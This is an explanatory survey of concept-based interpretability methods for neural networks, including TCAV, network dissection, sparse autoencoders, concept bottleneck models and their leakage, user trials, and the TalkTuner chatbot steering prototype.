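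Kim and colleagues saw this when they sorted photos of stripes by their similarity to a vector for "CEO". The top three showed pinstripes, probably because the example photos showed people in suits. Similarly, if most of the dermatologist's photos of ragged moles came from the clinic with the faulty camera, the vector could partly stand for dark corners. The app would then seem to rely on borders even if it was responding to the corners. Replacing the random photos with photos of smooth moles from the same clinic would remove that difference between the groups.

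TCAV also can't test a concept that nobody has thought of. A dermatologist who doesn't suspect that the network relies on the corners has no reason to collect examples of them.

### Discovering concepts without choosing them first

Software can propose concepts by cutting photos with the same label into regions and grouping regions with similar activations. ACE, a 2019 method, does this and then uses TCAV to score each group. One group might contain patches of blue-grey skin, but a person still has to look at them and decide what they have in common. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) argues that ACE's generic regions can mix several features.

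Network dissection starts from the neurons. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, compared the neurons of image networks with a large set of labelled concepts, including objects, parts, textures and colours. The user doesn't have to pick a concept, but the method can only find those in the labelled set. For each neuron, the software finds the areas of the images where the neuron is strongly active, and compares them with the areas marked for each concept:

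overlap score = shared area / total area covered by either

If the neuron is strongly active over 1,000 pixels, the label "horse" covers 800, and the two share 300, the score is 300 / 1,500 = 0.2. The neuron gets the label with the highest score. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reports that the original method used a threshold of 0.04. If both areas cover 1,000 pixels, 77 shared pixels are enough, so a label can reach the threshold while covering less than a tenth of the area where the neuron is active.

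*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) reports that individual neurons are significantly easier to interpret than arbitrarily chosen directions in activation space. This is a good reason to look at single neurons, although some respond to several unrelated things, such as cats and cars.

Newer versions allow combined labels, such as "(Cat AND White) OR Dog". *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) also replaces the human markings with a model that finds any object or property the user types in. The paper labels 512 neurons of a network that recognises scenes. On average, only about 21% of the area where a neuron was most active fell inside the area covered by its label. Labels based on human markings did slightly worse, at 18%.

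Even a close match would not show that the neuron affects the decision.

### Sparse autoencoders and their labels

If a network stores properties in overlapping combinations of neurons, labelling neurons one at a time won't separate those properties. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a long list. In *ConceptViz*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) built a tool for exploring such features in Gemma 2, a Google language model. In the version they used, each activation has 2,304 numbers and the autoencoder's list has 16,384 features.

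The calculation has two steps:

*z* = max(0, *W*₁*x* + *b*₁)

*x̂* = *W*₂*z* + *b*₂

Here *x* is the activation, *z* lists the strength of each feature, and *x̂* is the rebuilt activation. Training adjusts the weights to bring *x̂* close to *x* while keeping most strengths at zero, either by penalising their total or by limiting how many can be non-zero.

Suppose two neurons produce the activation (3, 3). The autoencoder could rebuild it from one feature along each axis, both with strength 3. If its list of features also contains the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71), it could use that feature alone, with a strength of about 4.2. The penalty favours the diagonal because 4.2 is less than 3 + 3. If the diagonal happens to match a property such as "ragged border", the autoencoder has isolated a property that neither neuron represents alone.

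The features are identified only by number. To label the Gemma features, the website Neuronpedia ran the language model on 36,864 text passages and recorded how strongly each feature responded to each word or word fragment. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini then wrote a description of each feature based on the passages with the strongest responses.

ConceptViz lets users check these descriptions in several ways. It plots passages by how strongly they activate a feature and how closely their meaning matches its label. A passage with high activation and a poor match suggests that the label is incomplete. The feature labelled "references to plants and plant-related topics", for example, also responded strongly to "plant" in the sense of a factory. Users can also type in their own text. One user found that a feature for heroic films responded to Harry Potter but not to Hercules or Sun Wukong, so it was narrower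 than heroes in general.

These checks show what activates a feature but not how the feature affects the model's text. To see that effect, users can strengthen or weaken the feature, which researchers call steering, and watch how the text changes. When a user strengthened a feature for superheroes, the model completed "My favorite hero is" with names such as Dr. Strange.

Twelve computer science students who had taken part in language-model research tried ConceptViz. They looked for the feature most relevant to "negative emotions" and then explored a subject of their choice. On average, they rated each part of the tool between 4.4 and 4.6 out of 5. The students liked the tool, but their ratings don't measure whether they understood the features correctly. Li and colleagues acknowledge that novices may have difficulties the study didn't reveal.

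### Turning concepts into explanations for users

An autoencoder only approximates the activation, so the network may use information that none of the features contain. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by inserting the autoencoder into an image network. The later layers receive only the rebuilt activation, so the output depends entirely on the features.

FaCT uses layers that compute a weighted sum of their inputs, with weights that depend on the photo. This allows it to divide a label's score exactly among the concepts, and each concept's activation exactly among the pixels. In one photo of a school bus, a concept for yellow contributes 4.3% of the score. The user sees which concepts contributed, where each concept appears in the photo, and other photos that strongly activate that concept.

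The names given to FaCT's concepts are less reliable than the figures for how much each concept contributes to a score. The concepts don't come with names, but an existing tool can match each one to a common English word. For a basketball photo that the network had labelled "volleyball", the tool gave sensible names to the concepts for balls and jerseys. But it suggested "rugby" for a concept that Parchami-Araghi and colleagues describe as a person with a shirt, and "flexible" for limbs. These were the best of the tool's top three suggestions. A user who read that "rugby" contributed to the volleyball score would see the exact amount but could be misled about what the concept was.

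*LLEXICORP* (Kůr, Bajger and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o to name the concepts. An attribution method first picks the five most relevant channels in one layer of an image network. A channel is a neuron repeated across the image. For each channel, GPT-4o names the pattern common to photos that strongly activate it and explains how that pattern relates to the user's photo. It then summarises all five explanations in plain language. According to one summary, a lizard was labelled "American chameleon" mainly because of the concept "lizards", which accounts for 41% of the relevance shared among the five channels.

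The second step can produce reasons that nobody has tested. One channel that contributed to the label "cheeseburger" responded to wooden sticks, and in the photo it highlighted French fries. GPT-4o's explanation was that fries are shaped like the sticks and often come with cheeseburgers, which strengthened the network's confidence. This may be true, but the explanation is based on general information about cheeseburgers. Removing the fries from the photo would test it. The instructions let GPT-4o report that a concept is unrelated to the label, but only after looking for things that often occur together.

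ConEx, by Elisha and colleagues, first uses a language model to list likely features of each label, such as a yellow beak for a hornbill. Another model searches photos of that label for these features. ConEx keeps the features that are common enough and cover enough of the object, and treats them as concepts. To compute a vector for each concept, it takes the average activation of regions showing that concept and subtracts the average activation of regions showing other concepts. The user sees a map for each named concept and a combined map for the decision.

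Elisha and colleagues suggest that this could keep incidental background details out of explanations, but the benefit is questionable if the network relies on those details. A language model would probably not list dark corners as a feature of melanoma, so ConEx could show the woman a map of her mole's border even though the app had responded to the corners.

*SketchXplain* (Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) turns concepts into drawings. Its network predicts concepts such as a raised eyebrow, uses them to predict a facial expression, and locates each concept in the photo. The software then draws 24 strokes, starting from lines in the important areas, and adjusts them until a separate model that compares images with text scores the sketch as similar to both the photo and the predicted label.

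Matching the sketch to the label is risky when the label is wrong. If the network mistakes a sad face for an angry one, the adjustment could make the sketch look angrier than the photo. Zhang and colleagues turn off this part of the adjustment towards the end, which should limit the effect. They also say the drawing steps go beyond the original network, so the method isn't mechanistic.

### Whether people found the concepts clear

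The participants in these studies did quite different things:

| System | Participants | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaCT | 38 volunteers | Rate how interpretable a concept's pictures were, from 1 to 5 | Much higher ratings than for ordinary channels |
| LLEXICORP | 21 volunteers | Judge statements about the explanations of eight photos | 75% agreement that the summary helped them understand the prediction |
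| ConEx | 58 people | Match a highlighted concept to one of five explanations | 72% correct, against 58% with ACE and 34% with another method, MCD |
| SketchXplain | 176 people recruited online | Identify an expression and its facial movements after a brief glimpse | More accurate than with the photo at 33 milliseconds, but not at longer durations |

The ConEx study is the strongest evidence of clarity because its questions had right and wrong answers, and guessing would have scored 20%. However, it tested only whether people recognised a concept, so it does not show that they knew how the network used it. The LLEXICORP volunteers could compare the text with the pictures but not with the network's calculations. They agreed that the explanation was useful 92% of the time for the most relevant concept, but only 56% to 58% of the time for the other four. Only 33% of answers rated the summary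 as more helpful than the separate descriptions.

In the SketchXplain study, Zhang and colleagues asked people which expression the picture conveyed, not which one the network would predict. People remembered the relevant facial movements better from the sketches than from any other explanation, except at the shortest duration. Heat maps shown without the photo were the least helpful.

Zhang and colleagues also interviewed ten people without clinical training about sketches drawn over photos of skin lesions. One found the edge in a heat map "too blurred". The sketches helped some of them notice uneven shapes and broken borders, though one said the lines took longer to understand than a simple outline. Their situation was close to that of the woman with the mole, but the interviews didn't measure whether the sketches led to better diagnoses. Zhang and colleagues also didn't test whether people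 could spot the network's mistakes, which matters for over-reliance, the tendency to follow a model's output when it is wrong.

### Whether the concepts were faithful

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues tested FaCT by deleting concepts in order of their reported contribution. The label's score fell faster than with other measures of importance, which is good evidence that the contributions are faithful to FaCT's own network. In a middle layer, accuracy dropped sharply after they deleted a few concepts that contribute to every decision. Such concepts are important to the network but can't explain why the woman's mole got a different label from someone else's.

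FaCT gets this faithfulness by changing the network, which lowered accuracy by less than three percentage points in the tests. Using FaCT to explain an app that a company has already released would therefore require replacing the app's network.

ConEx works with existing networks. On one standard network, its deletion score was 8.5, against 9.5 for the next-best attribution method, where lower is better. But ConEx weights each concept by how much the label's probability falls when software blanks out the concept's region, which partly accounts for its good score on a deletion test. It also did best on FunnyBirds, a benchmark of artificial birds where researchers can remove a beak or a wing and measure the effect. Its lead was small there too, with 0.64 against 0.61 on whether explanations included only the important parts. The concepts in that test were the bird's known parts, so the result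 is little help in judging whether a language model would list the right ones.

Kůr and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to follow the attribution method's results, but their evaluation consisted of the volunteers' answers. Zhang and colleagues measured how well the sketches matched the predicted labels, concepts and photos. A close match makes a sketch coherent, but the network could still have reached its decision another way.

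### The same network with different concepts

Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the same scene-recognition network with two sets of labelled images, ADE20k and Pascal. Of the 123 neurons they labelled by network dissection, 60 got very different labels depending on the set used. Neuron 239, for example, was labelled "pool table" with one set and "horse" with the other.

The concept vectors also changed. For 32 concepts, the vectors from the two sets had an average cosine similarity of about 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no alignment. Yet the vectors in each set detected their concepts reasonably well, so a probe's accuracy does not guarantee that it has found the one direction the network uses.

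A simpler method that predicts the network's output from the objects in a scene gave equally inconsistent results. It explained "hockey arena" with a grandstand, a goal and an ice rink when Ramaswamy and colleagues used ADE20k, but with a plaything and a road when they used Pascal. They suspect that differences between the image sets caused this. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of the Pascal images but only 0.5% of the ADE20k images. They recommend using images similar to the network's training data. For the melanoma app, that means photos of skin taken with phones, including some with dark corners.

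Some explanations also use concepts that are harder to learn than the label they explain. One explained "bathroom" with five such concepts: toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door. If a network can't reliably recognise a bathtub, it probably doesn't recognise bathrooms by first finding the bathtub. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that explanations should use only concepts that are easy to learn. Their evidence is indirect, because they measured difficulty with features from a different network. A network could also make some use of a concept it detects unreliably. Still, a developer can easily check how hard a concept is to learn before showing it to users.

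Explanations become harder to use as the number of concepts grows, even when the concepts are good. One explanation of "bedroom" was a sum of 37 terms, from +4.2 for a bed to −0.1 for a flower. Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 people online through Amazon Mechanical Turk to work with explanations of different lengths. Participants recognised 72% of the concepts present in an image when given 8 concepts, but only 57% when given 32. Most wanted no more than 32 concepts, but the recognition results suggest that a much shorter list is better.

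The same participants also predicted the network's output. They were right 65% of the time with explanations of 8 concepts and 60% with example images instead. Results varied widely between people, and Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that the concepts offered little or no advantage.

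## Networks that decide through concepts a user can edit

Researchers who look for concepts inside a trained network can't be sure that the network relies on the ones they find. A developer can partly avoid this uncertainty by building a network that first computes named concepts and then bases its decision only on them. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh et al., 2020) introduced this design. Users can also change a concept value they think is wrong, and the software then recomputes the decision.

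### From photo to concepts to decision

A concept bottleneck model has two parts. The encoder, *g*, takes an input *x* and gives each concept a value, usually between 0 (absent) and 1 (present). The predictor, *f*, computes the decision from these values alone, so the model's output is *f*(*g*(*x*)). The encoder is normally a deep network, and the predictor is often a weighted sum.

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested a model with six concepts that distinguishes two similar birds, Le Conte's sparrow and the Savannah sparrow. A smaller model with two concepts and invented weights is enough to show how an edit works:

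*z* = 2 × striped chest − 1.5 × warm eyebrow + 0.5

A "warm" eyebrow is yellow to orange. The formula 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns *z* into the probability that the bird is a Savannah sparrow. Suppose the encoder detects the eyebrow but misses the stripes. Then *z* = −1.5 + 0.5 = −1 and the probability is 0.27, so the app answers "Le Conte's sparrow". A user who can see the stripes switches "striped chest" on. The software replaces the 0 with a 1 and runs the predictor again, without processing the photo again. This raises *z* to 1 and the probability to 0.73, so the answer changes to "Savannah sparrow".

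Papers call this an intervention. It also works as a "what if" explanation, without the image generator that a counterfactual photo needs.

The explanation is exact for the predictor, since the eyebrow did take 1.5 points off the score. But the encoder is an ordinary deep network, so the user can't see why it missed the stripes. As with a concept vector, a concept called "ragged border" could really stand for dark corners.

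Developers can train the two parts in three ways:

- In independent training, the encoder learns from photos with concept labels, and the predictor learns separately from the correct concept values.
- In sequential training, the encoder learns first, and the predictor then learns from the encoder's outputs, including its mistakes.
- In joint training, both learn at once. The software minimises the decision error plus λ times the concept error, where λ sets how much accurate concepts matter.

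Bogani and colleagues trained their encoder and predictor independently. The predictor learned from the concept labels of just 51 sparrows, while the encoder learned its six concepts from 4,745 photos of other bird species. Because the predictor wasn't trained on the encoder's outputs, it couldn't learn to depend on the encoder's quirks.

### Where the concepts come from

Paying people to label concepts gets expensive quickly, because labelling a thousand photos for 20 concepts takes 20,000 judgements. Few datasets have such labels. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, surveyed the data used in 123 papers on these models and found that 72 relied on CUB, a collection of bird photos.

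Even human labels may not describe the photo, because CUB assigns them by species. A bird photographed from behind can be labelled as having a striped chest. To avoid this, Bogani and colleagues chose photos that showed all the relevant body parts and checked the labels. But they also renamed some concepts to make them easier to understand, and two of the new names describe different features. Participants read that "crested head" meant a small tuft of feathers, but the encoder had learned the concept from labels for a brown crown. The "warm-coloured eyebrow" was originally a buff nape (the back of the neck). A participant who correctly saw no tuft and switched "crested head" off was therefore entering "no brown crown".

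Some concepts are also vaguer than others. When two of the researchers independently labelled the items in their study, they agreed on 90% of the values for birds but only 74% for emails, where the concepts included "operational tone".

A method that needs fewer resources resembles the first steps of ConEx. A language model proposes the concepts, and a vision-language model scores how well each one matches a photo. The language model may be given only the names of the labels. According to *Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026), concept lists made this way can miss what is distinctive in the photos. The paper's examples from earlier systems include concepts about where a bird breeds and what it eats, which a photo of its plumage cannot confirm.

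In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) used an object detector instead of a vision-language model to label concepts in the training photos. A language model proposes the concepts, and the detector marks the ones it finds in each photo. Their network also computes concept values for text. It multiplies each concept's value for the photo by its value for a written label, adds up the few largest products, and chooses the label with the highest total after scaling. A user can type in a new label without retraining the network. The network builds on CLIP, a vision-language model. Its accuracy was on average 3.9% lower than CLIP's on data like the training data, and 9.8% lower on unfamiliar datasets.

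With real photos, nobody knows which concepts are the right ones. Skirzyński and colleagues avoided this problem by generating pictures of two types of fictional robots, called Glorps and Drents, whose type is determined by a known rule about their body parts. They trained bottleneck models on concepts from several sources, then had software replace the uncertain concept values with the true ones. An ordinary network without concepts classified 88% of the robots correctly.

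| Source of the concepts | Accuracy before corrections | Accuracy after corrections |
|---|---|---|
| The rule itself | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| A list that annotators might compile | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| The same list, with CLIP labelling the pictures | 71.9% | 53.6% |
| A list written by a language model | 72.7% | 64.1% |
| Single words ranked by CLIP | 74.2% | 68.4% |

The bottleneck model with the right concepts started out less accurate than the ordinary network but overtook it after the corrections. When the model used the annotators' list instead, it remained less accurate even after corrections. The list named only the six kinds of feet in the training pictures, while the test pictures had ten. For a robot with an unfamiliar foot, every foot concept on the list was correctly marked "absent", so a user had no concept to edit that would show the predictor whether the foot was pointed or flat.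 After all corrections, the model classified 77% of these robots correctly, compared with 92% of the others.

The bottom three rows are stranger. The software entered true values, and the models got worse.

### Leakage

The cause is leakage, which is information about the answer that passes through the concept values without being part of what the concepts are supposed to mean. Suppose the melanoma app has only one concept and this predictor:

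*z* = 10 × ragged border − 2.5

The screen shows the concept "ragged border" as present if its value is above 0.5. Two photos show moles with smooth borders, but one has bright corners and the other has dark ones. Dark corners are correlated with melanoma in the training data, so joint training can reduce the decision error by giving the second photo a slightly higher value for "ragged border". This adds little to the concept error, since the value still rounds to "absent".

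| Photo | Value of "ragged border" | What the doctor sees | Probability of melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright corners | 0.1 | No ragged border | 0.18 |
| Dark corners | 0.4 | No ragged border | 0.82 |
| Dark corners, after the doctor confirms the concept | 0 | No ragged border | 0.08 |

The doctor gets the same reason for opposite decisions, so that reason can't explain why they differ. If she then confirms that the border isn't ragged, the software replaces 0.4 with 0 and the melanoma warning disappears, even though she agreed with everything on the screen.

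Skirzyński and colleagues ran almost exactly this test on the robots. Instead of true values, they entered each model's own answers, rounded to yes or no. For the three automated concept sources, accuracy fell by a similar amount. The models had depended on the fractions, which any edit removed, so the corrections themselves did not cause the drop. With the rule's concepts and the annotators' list, true values helped more than the model's own answers, as they should. The researchers saw the same drop in accuracy on two real datasets.

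A fractional value such as 0.4 might reflect a blurred border rather than leakage. The sparrow model also used fractions, and Bogani and colleagues warned participants that the same set of detected features could lead to different answers because the strength of each detection counted. But the screen showed each concept only as a blue or grey box, so participants couldn't see these strengths, which the predictor used whether or not anything leaked.

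Leakage can also occur when a model uses a long list of concepts. Shi and colleagues point to earlier findings that, with enough concepts, the predictor can be accurate even when random weights produce the concept values. For example, suppose the network's last layer before the concepts has the activation (*p*, *q*), and the model computes "striped chest" as *p* + *q* and "white throat" as *p* − *q*. Neither value has anything to do with stripes or throats, so the names shown to the user are meaningless. But the model loses no accuracy, because half the sum of the two values is *p* and half their difference is *q*, so a weighted sum of the values can match any weighted sum of *p* and *q*.

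### Remedies, and a case for tolerating some leakage

The most direct remedy is to round every concept value to 0 or 1 before the predictor receives it, and to train the encoder and predictor independently. In the example above, both photos would then have the value 0 and get the same decision. Citing earlier research, Cagliyan and colleagues report that this makes models much more resistant to leakage but noticeably less accurate. Rounding alone doesn't rule out leakage in jointly trained models, because an encoder with dozens of concepts could still mark dark corners with an unusual combination of 0s and 1s.

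Developers can also limit how many concepts contribute to each decision, as Shi and colleagues do. This makes the random-weights trick harder, because the predictor can no longer reconstruct an activation from hundreds of values. The limit also helps users, who do better with short lists.

Cagliyan and colleagues replace the concept values with sentences. A multimodal model, which accepts images and produces text, writes several descriptions of the photo. Software deletes the names of labels and broader categories from these descriptions, and a separate text classifier then chooses a label from the remaining words alone. On CUB, the classifier was right 76.9% of the time, while two recent bottleneck models with stronger image networks reached 84% and 87%. It did better on food photos and worse on flowers, though the systems differ in too many ways for a clean comparison.

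The paper calls this design leakage-free by construction. The classifier receives only captions, which anyone can read, and no pixels. But it is itself a deep network and may rely on patterns of wording that have nothing to do with the bird. Identifying the phrases that mattered requires attribution again. Cagliyan and colleagues use gradients to pick candidate phrases, then delete each one to see how far the score drops. A reader of the captions therefore has the same difficulties as a reader of highlighted words.

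Some researchers don't want to remove leakage altogether. Zarlenga's 2026 position paper is titled *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*. The robot experiment suggests one practical reason to tolerate some leakage, which is higher accuracy. Skirzyński and colleagues also tested a variant called CEM, which represents each concept by a list of learned numbers and so lets through much more information from the picture. On the automated concept lists, CEM was right 84% to 85% of the time, compared with 72% to 74% for the plain bottleneck. Entering true values barely changed CEM's accuracy, partly because the procedure found uncertain concepts to correct in only about 5% of robots.

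Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the app promises. If the developer's concept list is bound to be incomplete, extra information can correct many decisions. But the concepts on the screen then explain less of each decision, and a user who was told they are the reasons has been misled. I would want the app to at least tell the woman with the mole that other features of the photo also count.

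### When software makes the corrections

Koh and colleagues supported their design with a simulation in which software replaced wrong concept values with the true ones, and the model's accuracy rose. Many later papers repeat this test, sometimes under misleading names. For example, Cagliyan and colleagues report a "human intervention" in which software adds a phrase to each caption. Accuracy on the 20 most difficult bird species rises from 41.7% to 55.5%, but the software takes the phrase from the correct species, which a person looking at an unknown bird could not do.

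Simulated users also tend to spread their mistakes evenly across concepts, which can make editing look more effective than it is. Skirzyński and colleagues compared a simulated expert, who was right about 80% of the time on every concept, with a language model that looked at the pictures and was right about 80% of the time overall. With the rule's concepts and the annotators' list, the expert's corrections achieved 42% of the improvement that perfect corrections would have brought, and the language model's only 11%. The language model did no better than guessing on whether a robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. When the researchers swapped the two sets of answers about knees, the gains swapped too. An editor's overall accuracy therefore matters less than their accuracy where the encoder is wrong.

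A design choice can also limit how much editing helps. Knees appear in both types of robot and the encoder can't detect them, so a developer might reasonably stop the predictor from counting knees as evidence against a type. When Skirzyński and colleagues did this, the model became more accurate before any edits. But correcting its concepts then added only 1 to 2 percentage points, compared with about 8 for the unrestricted model. The unrestricted model ended up more accurate, so a developer who compared the two only before editing would have chosen the worse one.

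In the same paper's second benchmark, a model checks Sudoku boards in photo-like images and passes those it is unsure about to a person. Each of the 27 concepts represents whether a particular row, column or block contains every digit once. A model could decide a board alone only when it was confident enough to be right 99% of the time. An ordinary network decided about 3% of the boards alone, and the plain bottleneck model decided about 80%.

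When the person checked up to three concepts on each doubtful board, the bottleneck model's share rose to 84%. Checking all of them raised it to 89%, but took the person so much work that the total saving was smaller than with no checks. Longer lists of concepts also make an error on a board more likely. If each of 27 concepts is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, 24% of boards contain at least one error. If each is wrong 3% of the time, 56% of boards do.

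### Trials with emails and birds

Bogani and colleagues ran the largest trials of these models with people. They recruited 952 people online and, after exclusions, analysed the answers of 705. Of these, 363 judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, and 342 tried to tell the two sparrows apart. About a third had studied how AI systems work, and very few built them. Each person judged ten items without being told whether their answers were right, and the five most accurate people in each group won £5.

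The researchers randomly assigned participants to get no help, the model's answer alone, the answer with its six concepts, or the answer with concepts they could switch on and off. They chose the items so that the model was right about eight of every ten.

| Help | Emails judged correctly | Birds judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and fixed concepts | 83% | 82% |
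| Answer and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

On emails, all three kinds of help improved accuracy significantly, with no significant differences between them. On birds, only the two groups that saw concepts were significantly more accurate than the group without help. Neither was significantly more accurate than the group that saw only the answer, so the trial doesn't establish that the concepts caused the improvement. People who could edit the concepts were not measurably more accurate than people who could only see them.

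The concepts did help some people resist the model's mistakes. On emails the model got wrong, people who saw only its answer were right 55% of the time, compared with 68% for those who also saw fixed concepts. This didn't happen with birds, where people without help had the highest estimated accuracy on the model's mistakes, although none of the differences was significant.

Participants were more likely to edit wrong concept values than right ones. They changed 22% of the wrong values and 9% of the right ones for emails, and 33% and 5% for birds. But about a third of the people who could edit never did, 31 of 87 in the email trial and 30 of 86 in the bird trial. When Bogani and colleagues excluded the 30 who never edited in the bird trial, the editable group's accuracy rose to 86%, compared with 79% for the answer alone, a difference that was just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

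This is the main evidence for the paper's claim that editing in particular helps, but it has a self-selection problem. People who choose to edit concepts may also look more carefully at the birds. Excluding non-editors removes the least engaged third of one group but leaves equally unengaged people in the comparison group. Bogani and colleagues accept that this may explain part of the result, but they doubt that it explains all of it, because excluding non-editors made no comparable difference on emails.

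Their own statistics make that reply less convincing. On emails, the exclusion raised the odds of a correct answer in the editable group from 1.65 to 2.04 times those of the group without help. On birds, it raised them more, from 1.98 to 2.69 times.

A comparison within the editable group is somewhat better evidence. People were right about 88% of the birds for which they edited something and 79% of the others. The difference remained when the analysis included only people who edited at least once, so it can't be entirely due to editors being more diligent. It might still be due to more careful looking, since anyone who notices a missing stripe has already examined the chest. A trial could separate the effect of editing from that of careful looking by giving some participants switches that don't change the model's answer.

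On emails, participants were no more accurate when they edited (82%) than when they didn't (83%). Bogani and colleagues suggest that concepts help most when the task is hard and the concepts are easy to recognise. The two trials differed in both respects at once, so they can't show which mattered. Edits also had much less to offer on emails. With every concept correct, the email predictor was right about 93% of test emails, hardly more than the 92.3% it achieved with the encoder's own values. For birds, correct concepts raised accuracy from 81.4% to 100%. (The labels describe the species, so a perfect score mostly means that the predictor can tell two fixed lists apart.)

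Two features of the trials limit how widely the results apply. The researchers removed the sender's address from every email so that people could not use it to spot fraud instead of using the concepts, but real recipients can see the address. In the bird trial, they excluded 38% of the 551 recruits, mostly for failing attention checks, and most of those who failed were in the group without the model's help. The people left in that group were probably unusually attentive, which would make the model's help look less valuable than it was. The results were the same in an analysis of only the first 400 recruits, whom the researchers had assigned entirely at random.

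Editable concepts made people more confident about birds than no help did, but not about emails. Overall trust in the model was similar in all groups, but people who had edited something were less likely than those who saw only the answer to agree that the system would do better than a human novice. This may be a healthy reaction, since they had seen some of its mistakes.

### Trials with blackjack and skin lesions

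*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller trial in which 104 lay people, mostly university staff and students, played the card game blackjack. A model suggested each move, and its concepts, such as the total of the player's hand, described the cards. Half of the participants had a model that was right 99% of the time, and half had one that was right 81% of the time. Some saw only the suggested move, others also saw the concepts, and 52 could change the concepts with sliders, which 23 of them did.

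People agreed with the model on 87% of the moves where they had edited something, compared with 77% of the rest. But the 87% counts a match with any suggestion the model made before, during or after the edits, so people who tried several settings had more chances to match. Only 77% of the moves with edits matched the model's first suggestion, the same as without edits, and 83% matched its last. The figures also come from only about 60 moves.

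Seeing the concepts significantly improved the players' accuracy, but editing them did not. Players who saw concepts without sliders chose the best move 91% of the time with the better model and 81% with the worse one, compared with 85% and 78% for players who saw only the suggestion. The evidence for this benefit is weak, because each group had only 13 people and the one-sided test just reached significance (p = 0.042). Bogani and colleagues also object that sliders make little sense for facts that are either true or false, such as whether the dealer's card is a ten.

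Furby and colleagues also gave 12 dermatology doctors and trainees ten photos each and asked whether each showed melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model was right about seven of the ten photos. The seven participants who edited concepts were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for the five who didn't.

The doctors in this trial agreed with the model's first answer less often on photos where they edited something (66%) than on the others (82%). Furby and colleagues take this as a sign that editing brought the doctors' trust closer to the model's true accuracy. It could equally mean that doctors used the sliders when they already disagreed. All 12 doctors could edit, so there was no group without sliders for comparison.

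In both trials, people's edits mostly made the concept values more accurate but rarely improved the model's decisions. Only 14 of the doctors' 93 edits and 29 of the players' 243 changed the model's answer. Furby and colleagues suspect that the models relied on different concepts from the ones people considered important. The simulated users in the robot experiment didn't have this problem, because the software chose the concepts most likely to change the prediction. A screen could help real users find these concepts by showing, beside each one, how much the score would change if they switched it.

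## Letting users see and adjust a chatbot's internal state

Users of the sparrow model could switch a concept on or off because its developers had built a layer for concepts. Most chatbots have no such layer, but their activations contain information about the user, and this information affects the answers. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, give the example of a user who mentions the Eiffel Tower and then asks for the exchange rate with the US dollar. The model gives the euro rate, although the user never mentioned a nationality.

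TalkTuner, a research prototype from 2024, displays beside the chat window what the chatbot has inferred about the user's age, gender, education and income. The user can pin any of these to a different value and see how the answers change. The chatbot is LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model, so researchers can download its weights and read its activations.

### How TalkTuner reads and changes an inference

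TalkTuner's developers built the controls in five steps:

1. A language model wrote synthetic conversations in which the user had a known attribute, such as a low income.
2. The developers ran the chatbot on each conversation, added an unfinished sentence of the form "I think the age of this user is", and recorded the activation at its end.
3. They trained a linear probe to predict the attribute from this activation. This reading probe supplies the values on the screen.
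4. They trained a second probe, the control probe, on the activation at the end of the user's own message.
5. When a user pins a value, the software adds the control probe's vector to the activations while the chatbot writes its answer.

The unfinished sentence leads the model to predict the attribute, so the reading probe detects what the model can infer when prompted. The control probe uses the activation from which the model begins its answer to the user's actual question.

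A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation *a* and turns it into a probability in the same way as the predictor in the sparrow example. The sum is

*s* = *w* · *a* + *b*

Steering adds a vector *v* with a chosen strength α:

*a′* = *a* + α*v*

Suppose the activation is (2, 1), the weights for "low income" are (0.6, −0.8), and *b* is 0. Then *s* is 0.4 and the probability of a low income is 0.60. If the user pins "high income", the software moves the activation in the opposite direction, *v* = (−0.6, 0.8). With a strength of 3, the activation becomes (0.2, 3.4), *s* falls to −2.6, and the probability falls to 0.07.

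This drop follows from the arithmetic, whatever the chatbot then writes. A changed reading on the screen is therefore not evidence that steering worked, so developers have to check the chatbot's answers to find out.

TalkTuner's reading probes were 94% to 98% accurate on the four attributes. The developers tested the controls on 30 questions per attribute and had GPT-4 judge the steered answers. Steering had the intended effect on 93% to 100% of the questions. This is a strong result for control, but it depends on GPT-4's judgement, and an answer can fit the pinned value and still be bad.

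In one conversation about a trip to Hawaii, the chatbot denied that direct flights existed when the user's income was set to low. A traveller on a tight budget might want cheaper suggestions, but her income doesn't affect which flights exist. If she saw only this answer, she would have no reason to doubt it. The control works like a counterfactual explanation here, because it lets her compare the answer with the one she would have got as a richer user.

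The case does not show how often the chatbot misleads people with low incomes. A pinned value can push the activation further than anything a user would normally type.

### Why an accurate reading is not enough

A probe can read a property perfectly from numbers that the model never uses. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, *p* and *q*. Both are 1 for users with high incomes and −1 for users with low incomes. The later layers use *q* to choose which flights to mention and ignore *p*.

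A probe that reads *p* and a probe that reads *q* are both right every time, so a developer can't use their accuracy to determine which number affects the flights. The developer can find out by changing each number for a low-income user. Adding 2 to *p* changes only the first probe's reading, while adding 2 to *q* changes the flights.

Choi and colleagues test a reading in two ways. They first compare it with the model's "revealed belief", what its answers to follow-up questions imply about the user. If the model recommends a dress for a friend's wedding, for example, it has probably inferred that the user is a woman. They then alter the activation until the reading changes, and check whether the follow-up answers change too.

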